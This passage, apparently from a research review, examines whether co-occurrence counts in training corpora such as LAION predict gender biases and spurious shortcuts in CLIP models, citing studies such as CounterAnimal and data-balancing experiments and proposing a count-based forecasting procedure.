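The last figure matters because a typical prompt, such as "a photo of a mechanic", also omits gender. Seshadri and colleagues showed how much this affects comparisons between a corpus and a model. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for 62 occupations, using four prompts without gender words, and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. They measured amplification as how many percentage points further the generated images were from an even gender split than the training images.

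| Training captions | Prompts | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 points |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 points |
| Without gender words and worded most like the prompts | Four standard prompts | 4.35 points |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

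Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind. The last row is the least informative, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the model follows the instruction. When only captions that don't mention gender were used as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points.

Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the generated ones. Girrbach and colleagues found many words that were mostly female in the training images but mostly male in the generated ones, so Stable Diffusion also seems to have a general lean towards men that the amplification figures don't capture. Some of this lean may come from outside LAION, because the generator uses a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP.

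Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions that contained a word, including those that mention gender. An easy test would be to repeat their regression with only the captions that don't mention gender. If mechanics are typical of other occupations, the gender shares from those captions should fit CLIP's scores better than the original shares do, especially for occupations that one gender dominates.

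### Indirect co-occurrence

A word can also acquire a gender association through other words. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "pilot". Even if the word appears equally often with men and women in the training data, CLIP may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

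Researchers studied this earlier in word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector based on the text around it. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) distinguishes first-order similarity, where two words often appear together, from second-order similarity, where they often appear with the same other words. On its scale, where negative values mean female, "nurse" had an association of −0.190 in the training text but −1.047 in the embedding, which the paper attributes to second-order similarity. However, *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) found that first-order measures reflect the bias in the text itself more accurately than second-order ones. Second-order measures could still help predict what a model learns from that text.

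Because a CLIP model has limited data and vectors of limited length, it gives similar vectors to captions with similar content, so a word can pick up gender associations from the words it shares captions with. This should affect rare words most. Suppose that "glaciologist" has 40 usable photos, half of them of women, and mostly shares captions with words like "expedition", whose photos show women 20% of the time. A model that weighted the word's own photos and its neighbours' photos equally would treat "glaciologist" as if 35% of its photos showed women.

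Girrbach and colleagues name indirect co-occurrence as one source of the 30% to 40% of the variation that their linear fit doesn't explain, but they didn't measure it. They suggest label propagation, which would adjust each word's share of women towards the shares of the words it appears with. Showing that this helps would require the adjusted shares to predict CLIP's scores better than the direct shares do, on words that weren't used to set the size of the adjustment. Noisy counts, ambiguous words and captions that mention gender probably also account for some of the unexplained variation.

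### Removing the correlation and retraining

Words that appear with men also tend to share captions with other words that appear with men. The *R*² of a regression with only the direct share as a predictor will therefore include much of the effect of these indirect links, so a value of 0.71 doesn't mean that direct co-occurrence causes 71% of CLIP's gender bias.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came closer to testing whether gender associations in the training data cause those in the model. They used classifiers to label gender and occupation in Google's WebLI corpus, then dropped about 10% of the examples so that the two were no longer correlated. This reduced the average association between gender and occupation in CLIP models trained on a billion examples each.

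In a further experiment, they trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples from a filtered part of WebLI. Here they also tried to remove the correlation between gender and a list of related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase". To test a model, they showed it one random photo of a man and one of a woman and had it choose the better match for an occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

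| Test photos | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and after balancing that share fell to 65%. Changing the data therefore changed the association, an effect that a correlation across words can't establish. But balancing removed only 12% to 28% of the largest difference.

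So much of the association may have remained because of indirect links or because the balancing was incomplete. The classifiers make mistakes, and the method can miss its targets when they conflict. In the smaller CLIP models, balancing the related concepts as well made the gender–occupation association worse than balancing gender and occupation alone did, probably because the additional targets interfered with the original ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the association comes from direct co-occurrence.

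The team also switched some models between the original and balanced data partway through training, in both directions. The association depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of which version came first. A forecaster would therefore need counts from every dataset when a model trains on several in turn.

### How strong the associations are overall

The share of women predicts which words have stronger gender associations than others within a model, but not how strong the associations are overall, because Girrbach and colleagues needed the model's own scores to fit the line. In the CLIP models that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained on unbalanced data, longer training on the same corpus strengthened the association between gender and occupation.

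More data can have a similar effect. *Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's CLIP models with models trained on LAION. Girrbach and colleagues, summarizing that work, report that going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the gender skew. The relative frequencies of ImageNet classes are similar in the two corpora. If the share of women for each word is equally similar, forecasts based on counts would be the same for both models and would miss the increase.

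*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compares many more corpora, using 131 CLIP models and 26 association tests. The tests use the same kind of standardised difference as *d*. They measure, for example, whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words and pictures, or whether women are closer to them than men are. In a regression on all 3,406 results, the training corpus significantly affected the results, while model design, model size and corpus size did not. Compared with models trained on CC-12M, the average effect was 0.33 higher for LAION models and 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, a corpus filtered for quality by a neural network.

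The study interprets these differences as a sign that filtering for quality increases bias. However, the regression also includes tests that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, where a strong association mostly means that the model has learned ordinary opinions. On those tests, models with stronger associations were also more accurate on standard benchmarks, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. CC-12M may therefore score low partly because models trained on it are weaker. The study suggests that removing people's names from the captions helped, but YFCC-15M, which kept its users' own text, did not differ significantly from CC-12M.

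In the gender tests, by contrast, more accurate models associated pleasantness more with men in two of the four combinations of images and text, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.27 between accuracy and the association with women. The study did not count how often women and men appear with pleasant words in each corpus. Girrbach and colleagues found that men and women appear in CC-12M in roughly the same proportions as in LAION-400M, so the overall gender balance is unlikely to explain why models trained on the two corpora differ.

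## Shortcuts found by testing the model, and whether counts would have named them

Girrbach and colleagues counted first and then looked for matching associations in the models, but researchers have found most of CLIP's known shortcuts by testing a model and noticing where it fails. These shortcuts are a check on counting, because if counts are useful, it should be possible to identify many of the shortcuts from them without testing the model.

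### CounterAnimal

The polar bear figures come from CounterAnimal, a set of animal photos that Wang and colleagues sorted by background. For each animal, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and discarded those in which the animal was small, hidden or hard to identify. They kept a class if the accuracy of their test model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. They labeled the photos with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". They did not use corpus counts to choose the 45 classes.

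| Animal | Drop in points | Accuracy on easy photos | Accuracy on hard photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | 46 | 87.8% (in the sky) | 41.8% (in a tree) |
| Polar bear | 27 | 97.6% (on snow) | 70.9% (on grass) |
| Black swan | 25 | 93.6% (on water) | 68.9% (on earth) |
| Flamingo | 24 | 79.7% (on water) | 55.5% (in the sky) |

Sky is the easy background for vultures but the hard one for flamingos, so difficulty depends on the combination of animal and background. Pair counts measure how often each combination occurs.

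No published study appears to have checked whether the easy backgrounds are the more common ones in LAION-400M. For polar bears they almost certainly are, although captions would understate the link with snow because of reporting bias. Vultures are a harder case. Sky is probably common behind vultures, but also behind eagles and kites, so it does little to distinguish vultures from them. Trees may cause more errors, because they are common behind owls and other perching birds. Someone who predicted shortcuts only from strong pairs would list "vulture" with "sky" and might never consider how strongly "tree" is associated with other classes.

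Choosing the groups by accuracy also exaggerates the gap. Suppose a class has 600 photos spread evenly over four backgrounds, and the model has a 50% chance of recognising each one, whatever the background. The best and worst backgrounds would still differ by about 8 points on average by chance. Testing other models on the same photos only partly corrects this, because photos that are difficult for one model are often difficult for others.

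The table shows results for some of the other models. The last column is the odds of a correct answer on easy photos divided by the odds on hard ones. Odds of 4 mean four right answers for every wrong one.

| Corpus | Image encoder | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 2.5 |
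| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's corpus | ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

More data of the same kind barely helps. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduces the drop by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Better data and larger models help more. DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B but gives a much smaller drop. With LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest encoder in the test.

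Most of this improvement disappears, though, when the drops are measured in odds. Wang and colleagues list 17 models that don't use a ViT-B/32, and the odds ratio is between 2.0 and 2.5 for all of them. The drops in accuracy differ mainly because the same odds ratio produces a smaller drop when accuracy is already high. This is roughly what the likelihood-ratio account predicts if better models extract more evidence from the animal while the background contributes as much as before. If this pattern holds, counts could predict the odds ratio without the model's size, but predicting the number of errors would still require the model's overall accuracy.

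*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that across 194 models, size and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 for the worst-off group in a test with one shortcut, and 0.05 in a test with two.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested whether backgrounds alone explain the gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard photos. They used a segmentation model to cut out the animal, placed it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. If the background were the only cause, the gap should have disappeared. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photos may be about 8.5 points harder for reasons other than the background.

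The method does work where the background is the main problem. On Waterbirds, a test set of birds pasted onto land or water, it raised the same model's accuracy on the worst group from 83.6% to 96.0%. So the background probably accounts for a bit less than half of the gap on CounterAnimal. It could account for even less, because cropping also enlarges the animal.

In the same test, AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes the object's outline as input, reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, including the background.

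Wang and colleagues found that the hard photos affected ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet less than they affected CLIP. So something about these photos is difficult for CLIP in particular, even if it isn't always the background.

Posture is one candidate. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may be partly behind branches. If LAION-400M mostly shows vultures in flight, CLIP will have learned less about perched ones and will do worse on them even against a plain grey background. A high count for vultures with sky would correctly predict the error, although the sky doesn't cause it. A tester would have found a real weakness but not a shortcut, because posture belongs to the animal.

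Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to trace individual mistakes to their causes. Their method divides a photo into regions with similar content, blocks one region at a time inside the model, and measures how far the score of the chosen class falls. If the regions that matter most lie mainly outside the object, they call the mistake background-driven. A ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of these mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore affected 2.0% of all easy photos and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains about a tenth of the gap between the two error rates. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi attribute 60.4% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal to confusion between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

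These figures probably understate the background's role. The method explains the score of the class that the model chose, but a mistake depends on the difference between that score and the correct class's score. If the model labels a distant polar bear on grass "brown bear", most of the "brown bear" score comes from the bear, even if the grass caused the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as confusion between similar classes. Their figures also cover only mistakes, so they leave out photos that the model gets right because of the background, such as their own example of a water ouzel that CLIP identifies from the surrounding water.

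Another method of tracing scores to parts of an image gives more weight to the surroundings. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) measures how much each part of an image contributes to its match with a particular word in the caption. For objects in COCO photos, a median of 72% of the positive contribution came from inside the object's bounding box in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but only 49% in one trained on LAION data. Some of the rest came from context, such as the tennis court in one example. Further training on COCO raised the LAION model's figure to 71%, so part of the difference may arise because COCO's captions are unlike those in LAION.

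Agarwal and colleagues built a test set, COVAR, that varies the background while keeping the object. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put the objects in 20 different settings. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, although the editing may have damaged some of the objects. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share of background-driven mistakes was 15.6% with the new backgrounds and rose to 33.9% when the objects were also resized. Pair counts don't record how large an object usually is in the picture, so a forecast based on them would treat near and distant objects alike.

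### Objects that stand in for other objects

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts that involve a second object. They ran an object detector over ImageNet's training photos and, for each class, compared the accuracy of OpenAI's ResNet-50 on photos with and without each detected object. They inspected the largest differences by hand, and the table shows the ones they reported.

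| Companion | Class it accompanies | Drop without the companion, in points | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | baby pacifier | 62.1 | water bottle |
| Can | can opener | 45.2 | letter opener |
| Hand | eraser | 18.5 | pencil case |
| Ring | whistle | 15.2 | padlock |
| Pencil | pencil sharpener | 8.4 | pencil case |

The paper's text gives 69.1 points for the pacifier instead of 62.1. As with CounterAnimal, picking the largest of many differences exaggerates their size, but chance can't produce a 60-point gap in a class with hundreds of photos.

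A search of the captions would easily find three of these pairs because "baby", "can" and "pencil" are part of the class names. They appear with "pacifier", "opener" and "sharpener" whether or not the photo shows a baby, a can or a pencil. "Can" is also a common verb. Counting the babies visible in images with "pacifier" in the caption would avoid this problem.

The class name may also cause part of the error. The prompt "a photo of a baby pacifier" contains the word "baby", so a visible baby could raise the score even if babies and pacifiers never appeared together in the corpus. Repeating the test with the name "pacifier" would show how much of the gap remains.

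The other two pairs are better tests of counting. People selling or describing an eraser have little reason to mention the hand holding it, so counting captions would probably miss that pair, while counting images might catch it. The ring that appears with whistles may be the metal ring attached to them. If so, it is part of the object, and a forecaster should remove it from the list.

Yang and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether a model's reliance on a feature is a fault. Their example is a model that fails on taxis that aren't yellow. Many taxis are yellow, but a taxi doesn't have to be, and counts can't show whether the model is wrong to rely on the color.

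All the photos in this comparison show the named object, so the gaps reflect CLIP's failures to recognize objects that are present. The evidence is weaker for false alarms, where CLIP detects an object that is absent. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) shows pictures from which software has removed an object, and CLIP still matches them with captions that mention the object. In one example, the food has been removed, but the best-matching caption still contains the word "food". These are selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

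### Failures that pair counts can and cannot reveal

A broader search suggests that visual shortcuts are a minority of the ways CLIP goes wrong. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's image vectors down into thousands of separate features, many of which people can recognise. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each feature normally contributes to the match with the class name. They then looked for photos of other things that scored almost as high as real members of the class, and flagged any feature that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual. They checked the flagged features by hand and identified 232 failures of four kinds.

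| Kind of failure | Cases | Could pair counts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous name | 76 | Only indirectly, through two separate sets of companions |
| Compound noun | 78 | Sometimes, if the count uses what the images show |
| Text in the image | 21 | No, unless someone also counts written words in the images |
| Visual shortcut | 57 | Yes, in principle |

"Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, which a dictionary would show with less work than a corpus. Pair counts would show "crane" together with "construction", and a forecaster might conclude that building sites are a shortcut for the bird. Testers would then photograph birds on building sites and learn nothing about the real problem, which is that the word also matches the machine.

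With compound nouns, CLIP can respond to only one of the words or combine them wrongly. *DiG-IN* (2023) found that a CLIP model gave high "waffle iron" scores to pictures of waffles, and high "wooden spoon" scores to pictures of a spoon on a wooden table. A search of LAION-5B for similar real images found many that confirmed the "wooden spoon" error. A ConvNeXt classifier also gave high "waffle iron" scores to some kinds of waffle, probably because ImageNet's training photos of waffle irons often include waffles. If photos captioned "waffle iron" in CLIP's training data often show waffles too, an image count could predict CLIP's error. A count would not help predict the "wooden spoon" error, because wood and spoons also appear together in photos of actual wooden spoons.

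CLIP can match a picture to a class because the class's name is written in it, and caption counts don't record text inside images. Text-recognition software could count it, but would have to process the images.

That leaves 57 of the 232 cases, about a quarter, as the kind pair counts are suited to finding. The proportion is specific to this search, which looked only for wrong images with high scores and so would have missed a polar bear that CLIP fails to recognise on grass. A high score also doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the correct name may score higher. Dreyer and colleagues also found that classifying with text prompts was more resistant to visual shortcuts than training a linear classifier on the same image vectors, but worse at handling ambiguous names and text in images.

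### Turning counts into a forecast

The shortcuts found so far suggest how a forecast from counts should work. Only the last step below requires test results.

1. List the pairs. Combine each class with each common word, and count how often the feature is visible in training images whose captions name the class. Qu and Xie, who counted caption words instead, acknowledge that they couldn't easily verify this substitute without images that people had labelled.
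2. Drop the pairs that can't be shortcuts. These include synonyms ("ice bear" for a polar bear), parts ("paw") and words for things that a photo can't show ("success"). A language model can do most of the sorting, as one did for GenPairs, but people should decide doubtful cases such as yellow taxis. Words that belong to the class name need a separate check, because the prompt itself contains them.
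3. Compare rival classes. For each pair, subtract the feature's PMI with the most similar other classes on the list of names, so that snow, for example, drops out where a polar bear's main rival is the arctic fox.
4. Rank what is left by the size of the difference, after smoothing the counts so that pairs of rare words don't fill the top places. Mark each entry as a likely miss or a likely false alarm.
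5. Fix the list. Publish it with the name of the model, the list of class names and the gap in accuracy that will count as a shortcut. Include pairs that the forecast marks as safe, from classes that are equally difficult.
6. Test the model on new photos. For misses, compare photos of the object with and without the feature, keeping size and posture similar. For false alarms, use photos of the feature alone.

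For the last step, a tester needs about 400 photos in each group, or 800 for a single pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when accuracy is around 50%.

### Why most of a good list would be wrong

Real shortcuts are probably very rare among all possible pairs, and this limits how accurate any list can be. The 1,000 ImageNet classes and Qu and Xie's 21,718 words form about 21.7 million pairs. Suppose that 500 of them are real shortcuts, and that a forecaster keeps the top 0.1% of the ranking, or 21,718 pairs. Suppose also that the ranking is very good, so that 400 of the 500 real shortcuts are on the list. The share of the list that is right is then

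400 / 21,718 = 1.8%.

In this example, 98% of the pairs on the list are harmless, even though the ranking wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand harmless pairs and shortcuts are 800 times as common on the list as in a random selection. Testing every pair on the list would take about 17 million photos, more than CC-12M contains. If the test wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless pairs, it would add more than 1,000 false shortcuts to the 400 real ones, so the confirmed pairs would need a second test with new photos.

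The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, as the table shows.

| Pairs ranked | Real shortcuts among them | Pairs on the list | Real shortcuts on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 million | 500 | 21,718 | 400 | 1.8% |
| 21.7 million | 5,000 | 21,718 | 4,000 | 18% |
| 21.7 million | 500 | 2,172 | 200 | 9% |
| 1.1 million, after dropping 95% | 500 | 1,086 | 200 | 18% |

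A shorter list is more accurate but misses more shortcuts. Dropping implausible pairs first looks equally effective, but the last row may be too optimistic. The filter might remove some real shortcuts, and the pairs that survive it are the hardest to tell apart.

Nobody knows how many real shortcuts there are. CounterAnimal doesn't show how many, because it contains only classes that passed its threshold. Testing random pairs wouldn't help either, because if 500 of the 21.7 million pairs were real shortcuts, a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

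This also makes it hard to tell how many shortcuts a list has missed. The practical solution is to check the list against shortcuts that other researchers found by testing, such as those in CounterAnimal and the table of companion objects. The share it includes would give a rough idea of its coverage, but only for the kinds of shortcuts people have already thought to look for.

For most testers, accuracy at the top of the list matters more than overall accuracy. A tester with 80,000 photos has enough to test 100 pairs. If 30 of the top 100 were real shortcuts, the list would be useful even if the next 20,000 entries were nearly all wrong.

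### Has anyone scored such a list?

No published study appears to have used a CLIP pretraining corpus to list likely shortcuts, tested the model for them and reported how many of those predictions were right. Qu and Xie used a suitable corpus, but they measured how accuracy changes with PMI across many pairs and didn't predict which pairs would fail.

*Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) comes closer to measuring how well counts predict errors. It examined objects that models mentioned when describing pictures that didn't contain them. In two cases for which it gives figures, 20% and 16% of these objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with something the description had already mentioned. A rule that flagged only each object's most frequent companion would therefore have identified up to a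 fifth of these errors. But the figures don't show how often the rule would flag a pair that caused no error, which is the larger problem for a list of millions of pairs.

*ReactBench* (2026) uses counts to choose test cases. For two objects, it calculates the share of images with the first that also contain the second, and the reverse, then selects pairs by the larger share. This keeps pairs in which a rare object nearly always appears with a common one. An editing program then removes one object from a picture, and the test checks whether the model still reports it. The same procedure would work for testing false alarms in CLIP. To test whether counts predict those errors, however, it would also need pairs with low shares, to see whether they cause fewer errors.

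Like a forecast from counts, the method *ConceptScope* (2025) looks for shortcuts in a labelled training set without first examining a classifier's mistakes. The researchers tested it on data in which every class has one known companion, such as a particular background. They took the ten test images that most strongly showed the suspected feature and checked how many contained the known companion. Because every class had a shortcut by design, the method never had to find a few hundred real shortcuts among millions of harmless pairs.

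*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most recent search for unexpected associations, tests a model without using training data. The model ranks a collection of images by how well they match a word. Other models write captions for the images and extract the things mentioned, and the method then compares how often each thing appears among the top results and in the whole collection. When AIMv2, a model similar to CLIP, ranked a set of face photos by the word "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 points higher among the top results than overall.

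Parent and colleagues show that errors in the captions needn't reverse such a finding. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a fraction α of the images that contain it and a fraction β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference,

and the sign is correct as long as α is larger than β. This assumes that both fractions are the same among the top results as elsewhere. A captioning model with the same shortcuts as the model under test could break that assumption.

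To see whether the associations came from the models or the photos, they repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 comparable associations, 14 had the same direction in both. The exception came from a model trained on LAION-2B, the only entry in the comparison from a LAION corpus. It ranked smiling people lower in the first collection and slightly higher in the second. Researchers could count smiles in LAION-2B to see which result matches the corpus, but this single example is a weak basis for testing whether counts can forecast shortcuts.

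CounterAnimal offers a better test that needs no new photos. For each of its 45 classes, someone could count both backgrounds in LAION-400M images of the animal and its closest rivals, then predict from the counts which background is the easy one. Random guessing would be right for about 22 classes and is unlikely to reach 30. People or a language model should also predict the easy background without seeing the counts, since almost anyone would choose snow for a polar bear. Counting is worth the effort only if it does better than these guesses or finds pairs that few people would think of, such as an eraser and a hand.
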